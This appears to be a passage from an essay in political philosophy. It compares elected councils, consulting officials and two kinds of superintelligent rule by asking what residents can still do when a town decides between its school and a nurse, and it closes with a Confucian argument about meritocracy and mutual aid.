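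A superintelligence that ran everything could talk to every resident, including the children and the old people who never go to meetings. It might think of something nobody else had, such as moving the town's clinic into the school's empty classrooms and using the rent to pay for the nurse. This could easily be the best decision of the four. Residents would still tell the system what they wanted, and could help a neighbour whose child was unhappy about the change. But none of them would have to choose between the pupils and the old people, or answer to anyone for the choice.

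| What residents can still do | Elected council | Consulting officials | Superintelligence, national policy only | Superintelligence, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out the facts and argue in public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only to inform the ruler |
| Make the choice between the school and the nurse | Yes, through councillors | No | Yes, though a forecast may sway them | No |
| Hold the office that decides | Yes | Yes, after a career as an official | Yes | No |
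| Dismiss whoever decided | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Run clubs, lifts and other help for pupils | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the ruler leaves it to them |

Residents have no control over the decision under either the consulting officials or the superintelligence that runs everything. A Confucian who is content with the officials therefore can't object that the superintelligence takes control away from residents. He can object that residents' children could no longer become officials, and that the superintelligence may also take over the help residents now give one another. If the officials close the school and forget to arrange a bus, the parents will organise lifts, and some will get to know families from across the river. A ruler that never forgot the bus would have to leave such things undone on purpose to preserve this kind of help.
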